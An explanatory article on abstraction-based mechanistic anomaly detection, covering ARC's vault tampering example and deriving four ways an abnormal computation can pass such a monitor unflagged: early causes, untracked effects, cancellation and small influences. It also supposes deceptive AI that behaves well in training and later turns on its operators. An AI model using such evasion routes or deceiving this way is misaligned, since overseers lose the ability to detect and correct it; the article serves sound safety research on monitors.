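# Anomalous mechanisms that preserve a neural network's high-level causal structure

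## What is an abstraction-based anomaly detector?

An abstraction-based anomaly detector is a proposed safety monitor for neural networks. It reduces a network's activations, the thousands or millions of numbers that make up its internal state at any moment, to a few abstract variables. It raises an alarm when those variables, or the relations between them, look unlike normal operation. The detector is meant to help people who supervise a capable AI system, because they may find nothing wrong with an output even when the system arrived at it in a way they would never have accepted. It might still miss a tampered or deceptive computation, because such a computation can produce the same abstract variables, related in the same way, as an ordinary one.

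### The diamond in the vault

The usual example comes from *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, published in late 2022 by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works mostly on AI safety theory. ("ELK" is short for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what its internal state contains about the world.) A diamond sits in a vault under several cameras, and a machine-learning model predicts what the cameras will record over the next hour. The owner could guard the diamond by giving the model many candidate plans for operating the vault's defences and carrying out one whose predicted images show the diamond still in place.

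The owner wants to keep the diamond but selects plans by whether the camera shows it. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera, the camera image still looks good. A plan could also put the screen there itself, and selecting by the image would not favor a plan that protects the diamond over that one. Researchers call this measurement tampering, which means making sensors or checks report a good outcome when the outcome is not good.

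If the images are identical, inspecting them more closely will not help, but the inside of the model may still differ between the two cases. Suppose the model correctly predicts the image even when the screen is badly placed and a strip of the real, empty vault is visible along one edge. It could hardly do that without representing the screen somewhere in its activations. For any prediction that the diamond will appear on camera, we can therefore ask whether the prediction came about for the normal reason, that the diamond stays put and reflects light into the lens, or for some other reason.

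ARC describes a heist in which a robber swaps a diamond for a fake between two frames of video, and the picture does not change. Normally, the picture stays the same because the atoms reflecting the light keep a stable arrangement. In the heist, the arrangement changed, and the picture stayed the same only because the robber built the fake to match. ARC extends the point to a replica that is perfect down to the position of each atom. A diamond normally persists because small disturbances do not shift its atoms, but here an enormous disturbance was carefully engineered to leave the arrangement as it was. ARC suggests that if the robber somehow kept the diamond on camera for the normal reason, it would be plausible to say that no theft had taken place.

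Much of the optimism behind the approach rests on that last suggestion, which depends on how one words the normal reason. "The atoms kept a stable arrangement" does not apply to the heist, but "the scene reflected light the way a diamond does" applies to it as well.

### The detection task

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the general problem of which the vault is one case. Erik Jenner and collaborators, in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* (2024), describe a task with these components:

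- a function to monitor, in practice usually a neural network;
- a distribution of trusted inputs, on which the network's behaviour counts as normal by assumption;
- a distribution of untrusted inputs, some normal and some anomalous, which the detector has to sort.

The person building the detector has the network, a sample of trusted inputs, and possibly a sample of untrusted inputs without labels. With labels, one could use ordinary supervised learning to train a classifier on examples of normal and anomalous inputs. In the cases that motivate the work, nobody has labels because supervisors do not recognise successful tampering.

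A mechanistic anomaly is an input on which a network gives an acceptable-looking output for a different internal reason than on trusted inputs. ARC describes the task in terms of a function f, a set of inputs on which its value varies around a mean E[f], and a new input x\*. The task is to determine how much of the deviation f(x\*) − E[f] the normal reasons account for and how much needs a novel one. Most anomaly detectors have a different target. A filter for strange inputs would flag a vault with an unfamiliar floor plan, even though the model might handle it in the usual way, and would pass a familiar-looking input that set off an unusual internal process. A filter for strange outputs can also miss mechanistic anomalies, because the same output can have several causes. One of ARC's examples for language models is a story in which a character answers a factual question wrongly. The model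 may lack the answer, or it may have the answer but treat the character as someone who would not know it or would lie, and the text could be the same in each case.

Another example is a backdoor attack, in which an adversary trains a network to do its job on clean data and to do something else, such as output very large numbers, when the input contains a trigger. This is artificial, but the experimenter knows which inputs carry the trigger, so it is easy to check whether a detector works. A third example involves deception. ARC imagines a video predictor that selects its outputs for their expected effect on the number of paperclips in the world. During training, it predicts accurately because inaccurate predictions would get it replaced. After deployment, deliberately false predictions may lead to more paperclips. Much the same machinery produces both behaviours, but ARC hopes that the variation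 in the outputs still has different sources, coming from the model's beliefs about the videos in training and partly from its strategy after deployment.

An anomaly is not always bad. In the vault, the diamond may appear safe because nobody tries to steal it, because somebody tries and a clever defence stops them, or because of tampering. If the trusted inputs contain no robbery attempts, a detector may flag the clever defence just as readily as the tampering. ARC treats this as a serious problem because people may want a system precisely for its unfamiliar solutions. A detector therefore has to ignore some internal differences, and its success depends on which ones it ignores.

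That choice would be easier with an agreed definition of a "reason" or "mechanism", but Jenner and collaborators say in *Concrete empirical research projects in mechanistic anomaly detection* that no formal definition is generally accepted, and that finding one is arguably the largest part of the problem. ARC's own attempt uses heuristic arguments, which are explanations that are weaker than proofs and that new information can overturn. ARC has also raised the concern that some pairs of mechanisms might be impossible to tell apart. Abstraction is another candidate definition. Jenner and collaborators think it is probably less general than heuristic arguments, but people can already use it to build detectors for large networks.

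### The abstraction map and the abstract step

The formal idea comes from Erik Jenner's *Research agenda* (2023), an early-stage proposal for describing the algorithm a network carries out without irrelevant detail. Jenner starts with computations in general. A computation has a set M of possible memory states and a function F that performs one step, taking each state s to the next state F(s). It also needs a way to encode inputs as states, a way to read outputs from states, and a test for when to stop. For a Turing machine, the textbook model of a computer, the state is the tape and the machine's current register. For a neural network, we can treat the activations after some layer as the state and the calculation of the next layer as the step.

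An abstraction map A is a function from the full internal state to a smaller set of abstract variables. Because A(s) depends only on s, it cannot contain more information than s does, and normally it contains much less. That alone is too permissive. One could let A pick out every hundredth activation, and the result would be an abstraction in name only, with no bearing on how the network works. So Jenner requires that the abstract variables have a step of their own. The abstract step G is the rule that predicts the next abstract state from the current one, and it has to agree with what the network does:

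A(F(s)) = G(A(s))

This is the consistency condition. It is easier to take in as a square with the full computation along the top and the abstract one along the bottom:

```
   s   ----- F ----->   F(s)
   |                      |
   A                      A
   |                      |
   v                      v
  A(s) ----- G ----->  next abstract state
```

Two routes lead from the top left corner to the bottom right: running the network for a step and then abstracting, or abstracting first and then taking the abstract step. The diagram commutes when both routes always give the same result.

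An exact G exists only if any two internal states with the same abstract variables lead to states whose abstract variables also match. An earlier essay by Jenner, *Good ontologies induce commutative diagrams*, gives an example where this fails. Somebody draws red, green and blue balls from an urn and records only the number of blue balls drawn so far times the number of red ones. If the product is four, there could be four blue and one red, or two of each. Drawing another red ball makes the product eight in the first case and six in the second, so no rule G can be right about both. Recording only the number of blue balls would work, as would recording every draw. In astronomy, the position and velocity of each planet's centre of mass are likewise a good abstraction, because they predict their own future values quite well without any information about the planets' surfaces.

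A consistent abstraction isn't necessarily useful. If A keeps the full state and G is just F, the consistency condition holds exactly, but nothing has been simplified. The condition also holds exactly if A sends every state to the same point, because an abstraction that tracks nothing makes no wrong predictions. In the *Research agenda*, Jenner proposes two further requirements to exclude these extremes. The abstraction should be as small as possible under some measure of size or complexity, and it should help predict specific aspects of the output that somebody cares about. Jenner concedes that much of the difficulty is that these two requirements are vague, and that more criteria may be needed to get abstractions that reflect how the computation really works.

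In practice the square almost never commutes exactly. Jenner calls such abstractions leaky. When a reader of the agenda objected that a safety result which needs perfectly commuting diagrams would leave most of the work undone, Jenner replied that nearly every abstraction of a neural network that people end up using will probably leak, but that the exact case was worth studying first as long as its lessons carried over. For leaky abstractions one needs a distribution over inputs, to say where the fit has to be good, and a distance d between abstract states. (The abstract step may also have to return a probability distribution over next states instead of a single one.) With a distance in hand, one can measure the consistency error on a given input, which is the gap between the two routes around the square:

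e(s) = d( A(F(s)), G(A(s)) )

If an abstraction is leaky, even trusted inputs produce some error, so the detector's alarm threshold has to be above zero. An anomaly that produces less error than the threshold will then go undetected.

Everything so far concerns states that the network reaches without intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also requires the abstract model to predict the effects of interventions, which are changes made to the computation from outside. In the simplest version of the theory, each abstract variable corresponds to a group of the network's variables, and the abstraction ignores any variables left over. A map specifies which value of the abstract variable each setting of its group stands for. For every intervention that the map can translate, changing the network and abstracting the result must give the same answer as making the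 corresponding change in the abstract model and running it. The most common test is the interchange intervention, which replaces part of the network's internal state on one input with its value on another input and checks whether the output changes as the abstract model predicts. In the vault, one could run the model on a scene where the diamond stays, replace the activations that supposedly encode "diamond present" with those from a scene where a thief openly takes it, and check whether the predicted image changes to an empty pedestal. If it does not, those activations may track the diamond, but the network does not use them in the way the abstract model claims. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps on which the two models agree about the output, and it provides a graded score for abstractions that hold only approximately.

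### Two ways to raise an alarm

Suppose an engineer has found a map A and a step G that fit the network well on trusted inputs, for instance by training both together to keep the consistency error low while the abstract variables still predict the output. When a new input arrives, the engineer can use the abstraction to compute two different scores for how suspicious it is.

One anomaly score measures how unusual the abstract states are. The engineer records A(s) on many trusted inputs, fits a probability distribution to the values (a Gaussian is a common first choice), and flags any new input whose abstract state is too improbable. People also apply this method directly to raw activations. Applying it to A(s) is ordinary outlier detection in a smaller and, ideally, more meaningful space.

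The other is the consistency error, which depends only on whether the next abstract state follows from the current one as G predicts, not on how common the current state is.

These can disagree. Let one abstract variable stand for "the diamond is in the vault" and a later one for "the diamond appears on camera", and let the trusted inputs include both quiet nights and open thefts with no tampering. The abstract step that fits these inputs simply copies the first variable to the second. On an input with a screen, the first variable reads "no" and the second reads "yes". Each value is common enough on trusted inputs, so a detector that scores the abstract states one at a time may find nothing odd. The consistency error is large, because copying "no" should have given "no". For the reverse case, imagine an abstract variable for the number of people in the vault, and an input with forty of them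 where the trusted inputs never had more than three. The abstract step may carry the forty forward without any error, while the state score goes off at once. (A detector that fits one joint distribution to all the abstract variables at all steps would catch the screen as well, since "no" followed by "yes" never occurred on trusted inputs. The line between the two types is blurry at that point.)

Such scores have had mixed results on real networks. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that did well on some tasks but none that worked across all models and tasks.

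### Why a partial explanation might be enough

Jenner argues that we should expect the consistency error in particular to detect tampering that nobody has thought of in advance. The argument starts from what a human interpreter could do. A toy version of the vault model works in two stages. It first predicts which of three states the vault will be in: the diamond is safe, the diamond is gone and there is a screen, or the diamond is gone and there is no screen. It then computes the image, which is the same for the first two states.

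To understand this network on all possible inputs, an interpreter would have to understand tampering, which may include kinds that no human has imagined. So the interpreter studies the network only on trusted inputs, which certainly involve no tampering. On those inputs, the working parts are a component for the diamond and a component for the image, which depends on the diamond component. The network has other components, but they never make a difference there, so the interpreter never learns what they do. The explanation is still complete on the trusted inputs, because it accounts for the value of each working component given the values that feed into it.

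Suppose the network then receives an input with a screen. The diamond component indicates that the diamond is gone, so the explanation predicts a picture of an empty pedestal, but the network predicts a picture of a diamond. Some part of the network outside the explanation must have caused the difference. To detect the anomaly, the interpreter only needs to see that something that never mattered on trusted inputs now matters, and may have no idea which part it was or what a screen is.

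The interpreter could have done this without the labels, because comparing each component's value with the value predicted from its inputs does not require knowing that one component stands for a diamond. A computer can make the same comparison with an unlabelled piece of the network, or with abstract variables that mean nothing to a human. The interpreter was surprised when the explanation did not account for a value, and the consistency error likewise measures how far a value is from what the abstract step predicts. An approach that does not need labels appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon understand large networks in full.

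The argument rests on two assumptions, however. The network has to represent the tampering, or there is no internal difference to find. The influence of the unexplained part also has to produce a mismatch between abstract variables. It does in the toy network, because the explanation includes the diamond itself. An explanation at a different level can fit the trusted inputs equally well and still show no mismatch on anomalous ones. For example, suppose an AI system behaves well in training because good behaviour serves its goals, then turns on its operators once it has a real chance of success. "It chose the output that best served its goals" is true of both periods. To distinguish them, the explanation has to include why the system judged that output to be the best one, which should involve its belief about whether a takeover would now succeed.

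The same thing can happen in the vault. Suppose the abstraction has a variable for "the cameras will show a diamond" instead of the earlier variable for the diamond. This works just as well on trusted inputs. With a screen in place, the variable is "yes", the abstract step predicts an image of a diamond, and the network does produce one.

Such an input is an abstraction-preserving anomaly, a mechanistic anomaly whose abstract states look normal and whose consistency error stays within tolerance. If s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on are the network's internal states on this input, then every A(sₜ) is typical of trusted inputs and every e(sₜ) is at most ε, the largest error the detector allows. Neither type of detector flags the input, even though the network reached its output for a different reason than it does on trusted inputs.

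## How can an abnormal computation look normal at the abstract level?

A detector that tracks "the cameras will show a diamond" misses the screen in the vault, but anomalies can escape detection in other ways too. The definitions of the abstraction map, the abstract step and the consistency error allow four ways, and a network with three numbers can show them all. The example and proofs below are an original derivation from those definitions, not a published result, although several papers on causal abstraction give relevant conditions.

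### A network with three numbers

Suppose one layer of a network holds three numbers, a, b and c. The engineer monitors a, which we can think of as a score for how good the outcome looks. The next layer computes the new score as

a′ = a + max(0, b − 1) − max(0, c − 1)

The function max(0, x), a standard building block of neural networks, returns x when x is positive and zero otherwise. So b has no effect until it exceeds 1, after which it raises the score, and c works the same way except that it lowers the score.

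On trusted inputs, a ranges from 0 to 10, while b and c stay between 0 and 1. Both extra terms are then zero, and the score passes through unchanged. An engineer who wants the smallest abstraction that fits will keep a, drop b and c, and predict that a stays the same. In symbols, A(a, b, c) = a and G(a) = a, and the consistency error is

e = |a′ − a| = |max(0, b − 1) − max(0, c − 1)|

This is exactly zero on trusted inputs. To allow for leaks, let the detector tolerate errors up to 0.05.

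The detector does catch some anomalies. With a = 5, b = 3 and c = 0, the new score is 7 where the abstract step predicts 5, so the error is 2, forty times the tolerance. Neither 5 nor 7 is an unusual score, so a detector that only checked how common each score is would have missed this input. The engineer also doesn't need to know what b stands for. Jenner's argument from the toy vault model predicts this kind of success.

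### Four ways past the detector

The abnormal part of the computation may be over before the monitoring begins, which we can call an *early cause*. On a normal input, the earlier layers set a to 5 because the scene contains a diamond, while on an anomalous input they do so because the scene contains a screen showing a diamond. If b = 0.4 and c = 0.2 in both cases, the two states at the first abstracted layer are identical, and so is everything after them. The error is zero because the consistency condition relates each abstract state to the next one and doesn't restrict how the first one came about.

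Starting the abstraction at an earlier layer does not necessarily help. At any earlier layer, we can define an abstract variable as "the value a will have later" and compute it by running the network forward from that layer. The abstract step just copies this value, so the consistency condition holds exactly for every state. Such an abstraction can start at the input and still assign the same value to the diamond and the screen. An abstraction can expose the early cause only if it keeps information that differs between them.

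A discarded variable can also affect a part of the output that the abstraction leaves out. Suppose that in a variant of the network, neither b nor c affects the score. The next layer computes a′ = a and, separately, w = max(0, b − 1), which is a payment to an account that nobody watches. On trusted inputs, w is zero. When b = 3, the payment is 2, but the score is unchanged and the error is zero. This is an *untracked effect*, and to avoid detection it must remain untracked until the monitored computation ends. If a later layer added w to the score, the error at that layer would be 2 and would trigger the alarm.

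If b and c are both 3 in the original network, b adds 2 to the score and c subtracts 2, so a′ = a. Either influence alone would produce an error of 2. The screen in the vault is a physical version of this *cancellation*. The theft alone would have left an empty pedestal in the picture, but the screen puts the diamond back into it.

Cancellation is unlikely to happen by accident. If b and c took values between 1 and 5 independently and uniformly, they would be within 0.05 of each other only about 2.5 per cent of the time. But training that penalised changes in the score, or penalised alarms, would push b and c towards cancelling. One advantage of intervention tests is that resetting b while leaving c at 3 would expose the cancellation.

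Finally, let b = 1.02 and c = 0. The score rises by 0.02, which is within tolerance. A *small influence* like this is often negligible, but not always. If the network treats any outcome that scores above 5 as acceptable, an extra 0.02 is enough to raise a score of 4.99 above that threshold. Small errors can also accumulate. If each of fifty successive layers adds 0.02, the score rises by 1 point. If each step is supposed to copy the score, a detector that checks T steps one at a time against a tolerance ε allows a total drift of up to Tε, which is 2.5 points for fifty layers here. Comparing the last abstract state with the first would catch the larger drifts.

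I don't need a fifth category, because these four cover every case that the definitions allow.

An abnormal computation can look normal at the abstract level in one of three ways, or a combination of them. The difference may have arisen before the first abstracted layer. It may lie in information that the abstraction discards and that has no influence on the tracked values. Or it may lie in discarded information that does influence those values, in which case the influences must cancel out, or nearly so, because otherwise the detector would react.

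### What a stricter consistency condition rules out

The abstraction in the example satisfies the consistency condition on trusted inputs and violates it elsewhere. Suppose an abstraction satisfied it on every possible state, so that A(F(s)) = G(A(s)) for all s. Take any two states s and t that the abstraction does not distinguish, so that A(s) = A(t). Then

A(F(s)) = G(A(s)) = G(A(t)) = A(F(t))

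and the next abstract states agree too. Nothing that the abstraction discards can influence anything it tracks, either at the next step or, by repeating the argument, at any later one.

Small influences are then impossible, because the error is zero everywhere, not just below the tolerance. Cancellation is also impossible. It requires a state such as b = 3, c = 0, where one discarded influence acts alone and changes the score, and the equation excludes every such state.

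Early causes and untracked effects are still possible when the condition must hold on every state. The variant network meets the condition because a′ = a for all values of b and c, yet it still makes the payment when b = 3. The condition also does not depend on how the earlier layers computed a. If the condition must hold only on trusted inputs, cancellation and a small influence are possible too, as the original network showed. Early causes and untracked effects remain possible because the weaker condition permits everything the stronger one does.

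The result also holds approximately. If the error is at most ε on every state, then two states with the same abstract variables lead to next abstract states at most 2ε apart, since each is within ε of the same prediction. With a tolerance of 0.05, no change to the discarded details could move the score by more than 0.1. Small influences would be possible again, but two influences of size 2 could not mask each other.

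*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) discusses a closely related requirement, the abstract invariance condition, which forbids an abstraction from merging two values that have different downstream effects. In the paper's simplest example of a violation, a nutritionist adds two types of cholesterol, HDL and LDL, into one total. HDL lowers the rate of heart disease and LDL raises it, so the effect of a given total depends on its composition.

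Another of their examples shows how an abstract model fitted to one population can be wrong about another. Claims succeed 90 per cent of the time under one cheap insurance plan and 10 per cent of the time under another. One company sells the better plan four times as often as the worse one, and a second company does the reverse. An analyst who studied only the first company's customers would expect 74 per cent of claims on "cheap" plans to succeed. The actual rate at the second company is 26 per cent, even though "cheap" is an equally ordinary value at both companies.

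Xia and Bareinboim address this by treating the abstract value as a probability distribution over the detailed values behind it. This makes the mathematics consistent, but it also makes anomalies harder to detect, because the discarded difference becomes part of the expected noise. If an abstract step predicts success with a probability of 74 per cent, it also gives rejection a probability of 26 per cent, so one rejected claim is no reason for an alarm.

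The states that some input can produce are a middle case between all possible states and the states that trusted inputs produce. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) draw a similar distinction for interventions in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. A strong abstraction has to hold under any intervention on the abstract algorithm, whereas an "input-restricted" one only has to hold for values that arise from actual inputs or from other such interventions. According to the paper, practitioners typically use the weaker notion.

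The difference matters for cancellation. Suppose the earlier layers compute b and c from the same signal, so that b = c on every input. Then a′ = a on every input, and the abstraction is exact on every state the network can reach. The two influences still cancel on an input with b = c = 3, but no input reveals the cancellation, because neither influence ever occurs without the other.

| Consistency condition holds exactly on | Early cause | Untracked effect | Cancellation | Small influence |
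|---|---|---|---|---|
| all possible states | possible | possible | impossible | impossible |
| all states that inputs can produce | possible | possible | possible | impossible |
| trusted inputs only | possible | possible | possible | possible |

Someone building a detector usually starts from the bottom row. The defender in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) does not know how the network was trained or on what data, and samples from the trusted set can only support claims about trusted inputs. The defender does have the network's parameters, and could in principle set b to 3 and run the next layer. Testing three numbers this way takes a minute, but a layer with thousands of activations has far too many combinations to test, so a claim about all of them would need a proof.

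A low average error does not replace such a proof. Geiger and colleagues define a graded form of abstraction that summarises the mismatch over a chosen distribution of interventions, using a statistic such as the mean. If one input in ten thousand has b = 3 and c = 0, and the rest are normal, the mean error in the example is 0.0002. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) starts from a stricter standard, which requires the two routes around the square to agree for every allowed pair of a context and an intervention. Geiger and colleagues describe its approximate version as taking the largest distance over interventions. In the example, that distance has no upper limit because b can be arbitrarily large.

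Whether a high-level model counts as an abstraction depends heavily on which low-level interventions are allowed. *Abstracting Causal Models* (2018) gives an example of a high-level model that fails the strong definition but becomes a sensible abstraction once certain low-level interventions are disallowed. Similarly, if we forbid values of b and c above 1 here, "a stays the same" becomes exactly right. This restriction is reasonable for describing normal operation, but it excludes the states in which cancellations and small influences occur.

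### What an abstraction may merge or leave out

Geiger and colleagues break the mapping from a detailed model to an abstract one into three operations. Marginalisation removes variables and links their causes directly to their effects. Variable merge combines several variables into one. Value merge treats several values of a variable as one. They prove that combining these operations can produce any alignment, their term for the assignment of low-level variables and values to high-level ones.

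A small network that finds the larger of two positive numbers illustrates this. Given 7 and 4, its three hidden units hold 3 (the amount by which the first number exceeds the second), 0 (the amount by which the second exceeds the first) and 11 (the sum). The output is half their total, which is 7. Marginalisation removes the unit with the sum, so the output now adds 7 and 4 itself. Variable merge combines the other two units into one variable with the value (3, 0). Value merge then reduces this pair to a yes or no answer to whether the first number is at least as large as the second. The output copies the first number if the answer is yes and the second if it is no. The inputs 9 and 4 would have given (5, 0) instead of (3, 0), but the answer is yes for both pairs, and the final output is correct either way.

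In the three-number example, marginalisation permits untracked effects, since we can remove b and w from the variant network and still describe the score perfectly. It also permits early causes when it removes the variables that record how a came about. In the original network, however, an exact abstraction can drop b only if it keeps whatever the network computed b from. Otherwise, the remaining variables could not account for b's effect on the score.

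Variable merge alone does not help an anomaly evade the detector, because if we replace b and c with the pair (b, c), we can still read off both numbers. However, it allows a value merge across the pair, which can hide a lot.

A value merge permits an early cause when it assigns the same value to "diamond" and "screen showing a diamond". It can also move a cancellation into the abstraction map. Suppose the engineer keeps a and the net push n = max(0, b − 1) − max(0, c − 1), and predicts a′ = a + n. The prediction is exact for this step on every state. The case b = 3, c = 0 now stands out because n = 2, which never occurs on trusted inputs. But b = c = 3 gives n = 0, the same value that a quiet input gives.

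This is consistent with the proof, which rules out cancellation between influences that the abstraction discards. Here the abstraction keeps the sum of the influences and discards only their separate sizes, which have no further effect on the score. Any harm they do elsewhere is an untracked effect. The nutritionist could likewise track the harm from LDL minus the benefit from HDL. If the two effects were additive, this number would predict heart disease well, but it would be the same for a patient with little of both and a patient with a lot of both.

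The tolerance permits small influences, which none of the three operations allows in an exact abstraction. Cancellation between discarded variables is permitted because Geiger and colleagues' procedure for constructing an alignment leaves the map undefined for intermediate values that no input produces. If b and c always rise together, the procedure gives no reason to examine a state where only one has risen.

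### Harmless and harmful differences

Most of what an abstraction hides is harmless, which is why the abstraction hides it. In the example, nothing depends on whether b is 0.2 or 0.7. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) gives a general test, which is that two values are safe to group when they are interchangeable for the functions downstream.

Geiger and colleagues recall an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, in which a bird has learned to peck at any red target. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would be misleading, since it would have pecked at scarlet too, so "red" is the better variable. But if the crimson paint were poisonous, "red" would still predict the pecking just as well, without showing whether the bird would be poisoned. Values are interchangeable only with respect to particular effects. The formal condition in Xia and Bareinboim's paper has the same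 limitation, because it compares downstream results after abstracting them, so effects on untracked variables do not count.

One abstract description can cover many harmless differences between networks. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) wrote six algorithms for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. For each algorithm, they generated 100 transformer networks with different architectures and weights but the same underlying interpretation. All 600 networks were at least 96 per cent accurate. Someone who wants to know which algorithm a network uses has good reason to ignore the differences within each group of 100.

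Sun and Toneva also define a measure of this variation, interpretive compression, which is the largest distance between any two implementations of the same interpretation. If the interpretation is the full circuit and only one alignment is allowed, there is only one implementation, so there is no compression. If the interpretation treats the whole model as one step and any alignment is allowed, every circuit for the task is an implementation. Their measure compares networks, whereas an anomaly detector compares runs of one network, but a similar calculation works for the three-number example. Among trusted states with the same score, the hidden pairs (b, c) are at most about 1.4 apart. Among all states where b and c cancel, the distance between pairs has no maximum. This wider range could include a harmful computation, but it isn't evidence that one exists.

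Cancellation is often harmless. Suppose an unusually bright lamp makes the diamond look better, b responds to the lamp, and c corrects for the brightness. Both rise to 3, the correction works, and the score is right. In another network with the same arithmetic, c might rise because the diamond is gone and b because a screen has replaced it. The two networks have identical numbers and are also identical in everything the abstraction keeps.

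Changing the alarm threshold cannot separate an anomalous input from a trusted one if both produce exactly the same sequence of abstract states, because any score computed from that sequence is the same for both. This includes scores based on the joint distribution of all the abstract variables. Early causes, untracked effects and exact cancellations can all produce such sequences. Lowering the tolerance from 0.05 to 0.01 would catch the b = 1.02 case but none of the others, and it would cause more false alarms on a leaky abstraction.

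The engineer could add b and c to the abstraction. Then b = c = 3 would look unusual, but so would the bright lamp. To tell the lamp from the theft, the engineer has to know what b and c respond to, and can't learn that from the trusted inputs or the three numbers. In this example, the engineer at least knows which two variables the abstraction dropped. When training chooses the abstraction map, the map may drop a combination of thousands of activations that nobody has examined.

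## What can hide in the directions a learned abstraction discards?

An abstraction map discards the directions in activation space along which the internal state can change without changing the abstract variables. A learned map usually discards thousands of them.

The discarded directions are easy to count when the abstraction is a linear projection. Suppose a layer has 4,096 activations, and the projection multiplies them by a matrix W with 64 rows to get 64 abstract variables. Adding a vector v to the activations leaves all 64 variables unchanged whenever Wv = 0, which holds for at least 4,032 independent directions. If an anomaly changes the activations only along those directions, it can't affect any score computed from this layer's abstract variables. A later layer may still reveal it, as in the three-number example whenever b changed the score on its own.

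### What different maps discard

Engineers often choose W by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the activations vary most over a data set and keeps the top few. An autoencoder does a similar job with two neural networks, an encoder that compresses the state into a few numbers and a decoder that tries to rebuild the state from them. Training reduces the squared difference between the original state and the rebuilt one. If both networks are linear, the best solution amounts to PCA, as *Position* (2025) points out. A nonlinear encoder discards different directions at different states, but no fewer of them, because a smooth map to 64 numbers can respond to at most 64 independent directions near any one state.

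Sparse autoencoders also discard directions. They describe each state with "latents", entries in a learned dictionary that can outnumber the activations, but only a few latents can be active at a time. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained dictionaries with four times as many latents as the layer had activations, and allowed 64 to be active. On a given input, the values of those 64 latents depend on only 64 weighted sums of the activations. The state can therefore move in the remaining directions without changing any active latent, until the move is large enough for another latent to displace one of the 64. A layer with 4,096 activations again has at least 4,032 such directions, though they differ between inputs.

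Training an abstraction map A and an abstract step G together to predict the output with low consistency error does not require A to keep a copy of the state. It can even favor discarding information. Suppose A keeps a variable whose next value depends on something A drops. G cannot predict that variable well, which raises the consistency error, and one easy way to reduce the error is to drop the variable too. Training for consistency may therefore discard a direction that varies a great deal, whereas PCA discards the directions that vary least.

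### Why trusted inputs do not protect a quiet direction

Suppose the vault model has a direction v that records whether a screen stands in front of the camera. The trusted inputs contain no screens, so the activation along v barely varies on them. The engineer would want the map to keep v more than almost any other direction, but training on those inputs gives no reason to keep it.

With PCA, leaving out a direction increases the average squared error by that direction's variance on the training data. If a direction v has a variance of 0.0001 and the least variable of the 64 kept directions has a variance of 1, keeping v in its place would raise the error by 0.9999.

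Other training goals do no better if the activation along v is always zero on trusted inputs. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes a linear encoder's weights along v in proportion to

E[ δ · (x·v) ]

where x·v is the activation along v and δ is the error signal that the loss sends back to the encoder. If x·v is zero on every trusted input, the average is zero as well, whatever the loss. The weights along v keep their random starting values, or shrink towards zero if training penalises large weights. Some trace of v might survive in the abstract variables, but only by accident.

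In real networks, low-variance directions can hold good evidence of an anomaly. In *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020) ran PCA on the 512 final features of an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A simple classifier that used only the top 9 components was right 94.1 per cent of the time, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was right 20.5 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

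The researchers then tried to tell CIFAR-10 images from photographs of house numbers, which the network had not seen in training. They measured the AUROC, which is how often a randomly chosen house number got a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen CIFAR-10 image. After subtracting each class's average, they got an AUROC of 88.09 per cent from the top 9 components and 94.05 per cent from the rest. An engineer who kept only the top 9 would have lost no classification accuracy but would have ranked such pairs wrongly about twice as often as one who used only the rest. House numbers are not an example of tampering, and these figures come from one network and one pair of data sets, but they show that a direction can matter little for the task and still matter for detection.

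### Feature collapse

Researchers found a similar problem in out-of-distribution detection, the task of recognising inputs unlike the training data. There, the network's own features lost the information, without an added abstraction map. In *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues used the term "feature collapse" for when a network maps novel inputs onto the features of familiar ones.

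The simplest example has two input numbers, both drawn from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a little noise, the correct label depends only on the sign of the first number, so the best classifier ignores the second. It treats the input (1, 1000) just like (1, 0), although nothing in the training data came near 1,000. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the second number stands for. Somebody should look at a value of 1,000 if it is a medical measurement, but the classifier is right to ignore it if it is the temperature on a distant planet.

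As a remedy, they added a training penalty that keeps the output from responding too strongly or too weakly to changes in the input. Penalising only strong responses did not work well, because a constant function never responds strongly but still collapses every input. They conceded that their explanation of the penalty was speculative. At any given input, the penalty has no effect on the directions the function already ignores, so in principle the collapse could still happen there.

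Some training objectives make the collapse worse. In *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied networks whose features feed into a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain away from its training data. The training objective includes a complexity penalty, which the network can reduce by making the features of different inputs line up. One such model classified CIFAR-10 images with 93.6 per cent accuracy but distinguished them from house numbers no better than chance, with an AUROC of 49.8 per cent. A version constrained to roughly preserve distances between inputs reached an AUROC of 95.9 per cent, but it also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not account for the whole gain. A second method scored 87.6 per cent without the constraint, which suggests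 that the severity of the collapse varies a lot.

*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that features that did not help with classification could collapse completely even when the network had to reconstruct its input. Distance-preserving constraints reduced the collapse, mostly because of the residual connections they use, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged.

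Later work studied networks trained on one narrow type of image. If every image in a set is an X-ray, knowing that an image is an X-ray does not help to identify the disease. *Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) proved that a network keeps no information about such constant features if it compresses its input as far as its task allows. Real networks do not compress that far, but the effect can still be large. When the researchers set a threshold that passed 95 per cent of familiar medical images as normal, it also passed 53 per cent of handwritten digits.

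They also tried features from a network trained on much more varied images, without further training on the narrow set. Only 0.9 per cent of images from outside the domain now passed as normal, but 79.7 per cent of images from unseen classes within it did. The broader features encoded the type of image but not the finer distinctions between classes.

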